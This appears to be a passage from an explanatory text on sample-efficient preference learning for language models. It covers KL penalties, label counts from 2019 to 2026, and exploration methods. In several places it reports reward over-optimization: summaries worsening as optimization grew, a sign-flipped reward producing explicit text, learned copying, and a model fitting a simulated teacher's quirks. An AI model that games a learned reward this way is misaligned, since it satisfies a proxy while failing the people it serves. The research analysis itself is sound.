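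Pretraining gives the teacher sensible candidates to compare and also gives the reward model a head start. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built their reward model from a copy of the pretrained model and added one new layer that turns its final 1,280 numbers into a score. Only about 1,280 of the 774 million weights therefore started at random. PEBBLE's reward model for Walker starts with every weight random and has to learn from the labels which of the 24 state values matter.

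The third benefit is a reference policy, a fixed copy of the starting model that keeps training close to fluent text.

### The KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues did not train the policy on the learned reward r alone. They used

modified reward = r(x, y) − β·log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the policy in training, ρ is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between π and ρ, which measures how far training has moved the policy. The divergence is in nats if the logarithm is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

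Suppose the reference policy gives a response a probability of 0.001 and the trained policy gives it 0.01. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the response's reward. Making the response ten times as likely is worthwhile only if its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by more than 0.23.

When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for positive sentiment without the penalty that kept it close to natural language, it wrote strings of cheerful, disconnected words. The labelers judged only how happy a continuation was, so the penalty had to supply the coherence. A bug once reversed the sign of the reward while training still kept the model close to natural language. The model then wrote fluent but sexually explicit text, the worst kind under the labelers' instructions, even when the opening was innocent.

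Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two further reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. They also found that as they weakened the penalty and optimized harder against one reward model, people liked the summaries better at first and then less, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

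If training reaches the best possible policy under the penalty, that policy is

π(y | x) proportional to ρ(y | x)·exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training thus reweights what the reference policy already does. Suppose the reference gives a dull answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, and the good one has a reward 1 higher. Training raises the probability of the good answer to 45% if β is 0.5, and to 99.96% if β is 0.1.

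### Four bits from sixteen responses

The saving from pretraining is easiest to see for a single response. Picking the best of 16 responses supplies at most log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Specifying a text of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, with every word equally likely, takes

100 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 1,560 bits

If each choice conveyed 4 bits, a teacher would need about 390 perfect choices to specify one response. A language model with random weights would be like an agent trying random sequences on a much longer version of the ten-step lock, and nearly every pair would be two strings of gibberish.

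The figure of 1,560 bits is too high, because many different texts would answer a request well. The comparison also leaves out that the reward model applies what it learns from a label to every later prompt, not just to one response. It still shows how large the gap is between writing a text and choosing one.

The KL divergence gives a similar estimate for an actual run. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β so that the sentiment policy ended 10 nats, or 14 bits, from its reference policy. Their continuations were 24 tokens long, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a policy that started with uniformly random tokens and learned to write one particular continuation would end 375 bits from where it started. Fine-tuning on preferences moved the policy about 4% as far.

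### Label counts from 2019 to 2023

The largest label count in this period is Meta's, for the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023). The projects used different forms of label, so their counts are not in the same unit.

| Source | Task | Count | One label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Continuing a story in a given style | 5,000 per style | Best of four |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summarizing articles or Reddit posts | 60,000 | Best of four |
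| Stiennon and colleagues | Summarizing Reddit posts | 64,832 | Better of two |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Following instructions of many kinds | 33,000 prompts | Ranking of several responses |
| *Llama 2* | Helpful and safe conversation | Over 1 million | Better of two |

The style tasks are the closest match to a control task, because one simple goal applies to every prompt. With 5,000 labels, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's in 88% of contexts for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Budgets of 10,000 and 20,000 labels did no better. Labeling only samples from the starting model worked as well as collecting labels throughout training, although the same approach did poorly on Christiano and colleagues' robot and game tasks. The pretrained model's first samples evidently contained enough of the target style to learn from.

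Summarization was harder, and collecting labels during training helped there. Labelers preferred the resulting summaries to those from an equally large batch of labels collected before training in roughly two-thirds of cases, though Ziegler and colleagues warn that results varied a lot between runs. Training on the 60,000 labels also unintentionally led the model to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The original model had copied occasionally, and was accurate when it did. Labelers penalized inaccuracy but were not told to penalize copying, so training made copying more frequent.

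For the later summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely, and the labelers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons. Achieving this consistency across the training set took thousands of hours of labelers' time. If we take 2,000 hours as a minimum, each comparison took nearly two minutes, whereas raters of robot clips took three to five seconds.

A diagram in the InstructGPT paper shows a labeler ranking four responses, which implies a comparison for each of six pairs. If every prompt had four responses, 33,000 rankings would yield 198,000 comparisons. These would carry less information than 198,000 separate comparisons, because four items have only 24 possible orders. A ranking therefore supplies at most 4.6 bits, while six separate comparisons can supply 6. Ouyang and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts that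 had no human labels.

Meta collected its million comparisons in 14 batches. As the chat model improved, the share of pairs that labelers rated as nearly equal rose sharply, and the share with a clear winner fell. Choosing between two equally good answers poses the same problem as choosing between two equally bad clips early in training. A million labels collected this way contain much less information than a million labels on easy pairs.

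Label counts leave out some of the labels a project uses or collects. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers train their models, describes a 2022 project that trained a helpful and harmless assistant. The project first trained its reward models on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using the communities' votes as the preference signal instead of paid labels. It also discarded comparisons in which the crowdworker had expressed only the weakest preference, even though these had taken labelers' time.

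Counts of human labels for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The most detailed recent figures come from research with simulated teachers.

### Efficient Exploration at Scale

The largest reported saving of labels for a language model comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of a standard method trained on 200,000.

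The experiments started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, summarization, mathematics, science and other subjects, and each prompt received one label. The human teacher was replaced by a reward model that was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses and sampled its preference with the Bradley-Terry probability, like the noisy teacher in *B-Pref*.

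The method repeats five steps:

1. The current model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. It draws every token from the five most probable ones, which makes the responses vary.
2. For each prompt, 100 reward heads predict the winner of every pair among the 16 responses, or 120 pairs. A head is a small network on top of the shared language model.
3. The method picks the pair with the highest variance among the 100 predictions and sends it to the teacher. This is disagreement sampling, applied to the responses to one prompt.
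4. The reward model and then each head train on the 64 answers.
5. The language model trains on the updated reward, using these 64 prompts and another 64 for which it writes 16 responses each without asking the teacher.

One label therefore comes with 32 written responses. The teacher judges two of them, and the reward model scores the rest.

The heads address a weakness that Driss and colleagues saw in small ensembles, whose members soon give similar rewards. Each head combines a trainable network with a fixed random one. The fixed networks differ from head to head, so the heads should agree only where training on the labels has made them agree. The extra networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters, far less than 100 full copies of a nine-billion-parameter model would add.

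Pretraining also makes ensemble disagreement useful before any labels exist. In control, untrained ensembles don't help with the first queries, but on top of a pretrained language model, even random heads give similar scores to texts that mean the same thing. Asghari and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt about whether a comment on drinking water is positive or negative. Untrained heads disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about "positive" and "Neutral." The evidence is two examples that the researchers chose for being simple and extreme.

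To train the policy, the method compares a response Y with another response Y′ and uses the signal

predicted probability that Y beats Y′ − ½ + ε

A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The small constant ε, called the affirmative nudge, slightly raises the signal for every sampled response. If ε were 0.01 and Y had a 70% chance of winning, the signals for Y and Y′ would be 0.21 and −0.19 instead of 0.20 and −0.20. Without the nudge, performance in online training rose and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the model avoided the collapse but gave worse results. The method's KL penalty ties the policy to a moving average of its own recent weights, so the policy can drift further from its start than a fixed reference would allow.

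### How far the tenfold gain carries

Asghari and colleagues compared four methods on 1,000 held-out prompts, measuring how often the teacher would prefer each trained model to the starting model. The offline baseline collects all its labels on responses from the starting model, fits a reward model, and only then trains the policy. A periodic version repeats this every 25,600 labels. An online version updates the reward model and policy after every 64 labels but picks its pairs at random. The fourth method picks pairs by disagreement. It did best, and all three alternatives did much better than the offline baseline.

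The tenfold figure compares that version with offline training, so it combines the benefits of fresh responses and of choosing pairs. QPA's locomotion results showed a similar advantage for recent clips. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration for language models reported two- to fivefold gains on a narrower range of prompts.

The result comes from a simulated teacher, and nobody has yet shown that 20,000 human labels would work as well as 200,000. The teacher both supplied the labels and judged the outcome, so a model that learned the teacher's quirks would score well. Its errors are also random in the way the reward model assumes, whereas people get tired, misread instructions and take shortcuts, as the labelers who favored copied sentences seem to have done. The researchers developed all four methods by trial and error, and do not give enough detail for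 others to reproduce them.

The claim of a 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted each method's win rate with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n / a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and the data determine a and b. The two curves predict that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline training. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the exponent b has to be about 2.2 times as large for their method as for the offline one. A small error in either exponent changes the prediction a great deal, because a billion labels is 5,000 times the 200,000 in the experiment. The curve also assumes that offline training keeps improving slowly forever. If it leveled off, no number of offline labels would match the better method, and the ratio would have no meaning.

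### Comparing a robot with a chatbot

Three runs show how little the label totals share. The robot-arm run is SENIOR's on the Door Lock task.

| | Robot arm | Cheerful continuations | Mixed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | SENIOR | Ziegler and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues |
| Labels | 250 | 5,000 | Under 20,000 |
| Task | One movement | One style for any story excerpt | A different request for every label |
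| Teacher | Program that never errs | People, who often disagreed | Reward model that answers partly at random |
| Free practice | 1 million steps | 2 million continuations | About 640,000 responses |
| Practice per label | 4,000 steps | 400 continuations | 32 responses |
| Starting point | Random torques | Fluent fiction | Fluent answers to instructions |

A fair comparison would first fix the task. Door Lock has one goal, and each further movement needs its own labels, so a robot that needed 250 labels for each of 1,000 unrelated movements would need 250,000. Dividing a language model's labels by its number of prompts would also be misleading, because labels on one prompt help with others. Stiennon and colleagues trained two reward models on Reddit summaries, and the larger one agreed with labelers on 66.5% of comparisons between news summaries, which it had not seen in training. Labelers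 agreed with one another on 66.9%.

Teacher noise also reduces the information in each label. If we treat the 77% agreement between labelers and researchers as the rate of correct answers, the earlier information formula gives about 0.22 bits per answer, compared with 1 bit from an ideal teacher. On this estimate, the 64,832 human comparisons carry as much information as about 14,000 error-free ones. The estimate is rough because the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and many of the pairs may have no correct answer.

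Unlabeled interaction can replace labels in both settings, so a method that uses more of it should need fewer labels. But simulating a step and generating a response take very different amounts of compute. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune their larger model by reinforcement learning.

The last difference is how far the policy has to move. The sentiment policy moved a KL divergence of 10 nats over a 24-token continuation, about 0.4 nats per token. For Walker, suppose the starting policy draws each of the six torques uniformly between −1 and 1, and the trained policy draws each one from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The divergence is then about 1.6 nats per torque, 9.5 per step and 470 over a one-second clip. The exact figure depends on the assumed spread, but the Walker policy clearly moves much further.

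The robot gets most of the way from its initial policy to the target behavior by practicing with the learned reward, and the teacher never has to specify the torques. Starting far from the target still requires more labels, because the reward model has to be accurate for falling, then standing, then shuffling, then walking. This would explain why collecting labels throughout training is so important in control and made no difference on the style tasks.

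No experiment holds the task, the teacher and the amount of practice fixed while changing only a language model's prior. The closest evidence comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the labels raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, doubling the model's size helps about as much as tripling the labels. A larger model has learned more in pretraining but also has more capacity to fit the labels, so the prior may not account for the whole gain.

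### Which pairs deserve a label

Even when a model can produce many plausible responses, the learning algorithm must still choose which pairs to have labeled. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticize rules that choose pairs only by how uncertain their reward gap is. Suppose the data place the reward gap between two responses from 1 to 5, and the gap for another pair from −0.3 to 0.5. The first range is five times as wide, but the better response is already known. The second range includes zero, so a label could still change the ranking. Their algorithms therefore weigh the width of the range against its distance from zero, and they report better reward models with the same number of labels on real preference data.

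Their goal is to rank every pair correctly, including the closest ones. This is hard with a noisy teacher, because the information in a label shrinks with the square of the gap between the two responses. A policy may also gain little from learning which of two nearly equal responses is slightly better. The rule is better suited to a reward model that has to grade fine differences than to a chatbot that mainly has to avoid bad responses.

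These choices cannot add anything to the set of candidates. Zhao and Jun assume that each prompt comes with two responses already written.

### Responses the model never proposes

Under the KL penalty, a response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability. But language models give almost every text some small probability, and the penalty is often weak. For InstructGPT, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* cites a best penalty coefficient β of about 0.01 to 0.02. At 0.02, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's weight by e⁵⁰, which could make even a very unlikely response the most probable one.

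But the policy first has to write that response. If a useful approach appears in one response out of 1,000, 16 samples have a 1.6% chance of containing it. Over 20,000 prompts, about 320 sets of candidates would include it, which is enough for a teacher to notice. If it appears once in ten million responses, it would be expected to appear 0.03 times in all 320,000 samples. Sampling only from the five most probable tokens at each position lowers the odds further, because it excludes any response that needs a less likely token. A prior therefore makes ordinary behavior easy to find but leaves unusual behavior about as hard to find as the sequence that opens the ten-step lock.

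Several recent methods reward a language model for producing unfamiliar responses. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a model can stop producing a kind of response too early, after it loses a few comparisons by chance. Their method, DEPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy and treats β·log(π/ρ) as the reward.

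DEPO adds a bonus for pairs unlike those the teacher has already judged:

bonus = γ·√(ψᵀ·V⁻¹·ψ)

Here ψ is the difference between the two responses' features, which come from the language model's last layer, and V summarizes the differences in all earlier pairs. REGIME uses the expression under the root as its score for choosing policy pairs. The number γ scales the bonus so that a typical pair receives about 0.02.

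In three rounds of training on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a simulated teacher, DEPO beat the starting model on 74.1% of held-out prompts, compared with 72.5% for plain DPO and 73.2% for POPO, an earlier exploration method. Its labeled pairs also covered a wider range of features. Gains were larger on programming problems, where the teacher counted how many tests each program passed. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems and 18.8% of medium ones, compared with 57.6% and 14.5% for DPO.

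It is unclear how much of this comes from the bonus. The training objective passes the bonus through a logistic function, so adding 0.02 changes the strength of the push on a response by at most about 2%. The objective also contains a general push toward sampled responses, and POPO has a similar term. Zhang and colleagues varied the size of both terms and found that moderate values worked best, but they report no run with only the bonus set to zero. They also gave all methods the same number of rounds, so their results show better performance for the same feedback but do not measure how many labels were saved.

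*Towards Efficient Online Exploration* shows that a bonus can also misdirect exploration. In its example, there are three possible responses, A is the best, and the reference policy gives each the same probability. The existing method VPO favors responses whose reward could be high relative to a comparison policy, which here mostly chooses A. If A is missing from the first pair, B and C both remain uncertain relative to A, so VPO favors them. VPO draws both responses in the next pair from its current policy, so it compares B with C and learns nothing about how either compares with A.

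The paper proves that, with at least 16% probability, VPO stays clearly worse than the best policy for up to e^(r_max/β) / 2 rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward. If r_max/β is 20, this is about 240 million rounds. The paper's remedy is to compare each policy with the previous one. This avoids the exponential delay, but the guaranteed bound still grows with the square of the number of possible responses, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ texts of 100 words. The theorem covers a problem with no prompts and a short list of responses, so it is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting a chatbot's label budget.

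People can also widen the prior directly by writing responses that the model would not produce, as contractors did in their demonstrations for InstructGPT. It is unclear whether their time would have been better spent on more demonstrations or more labels. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to test this on summaries by collecting human-written examples that took as much effort as their comparisons, but the comparisons had already cost too much.
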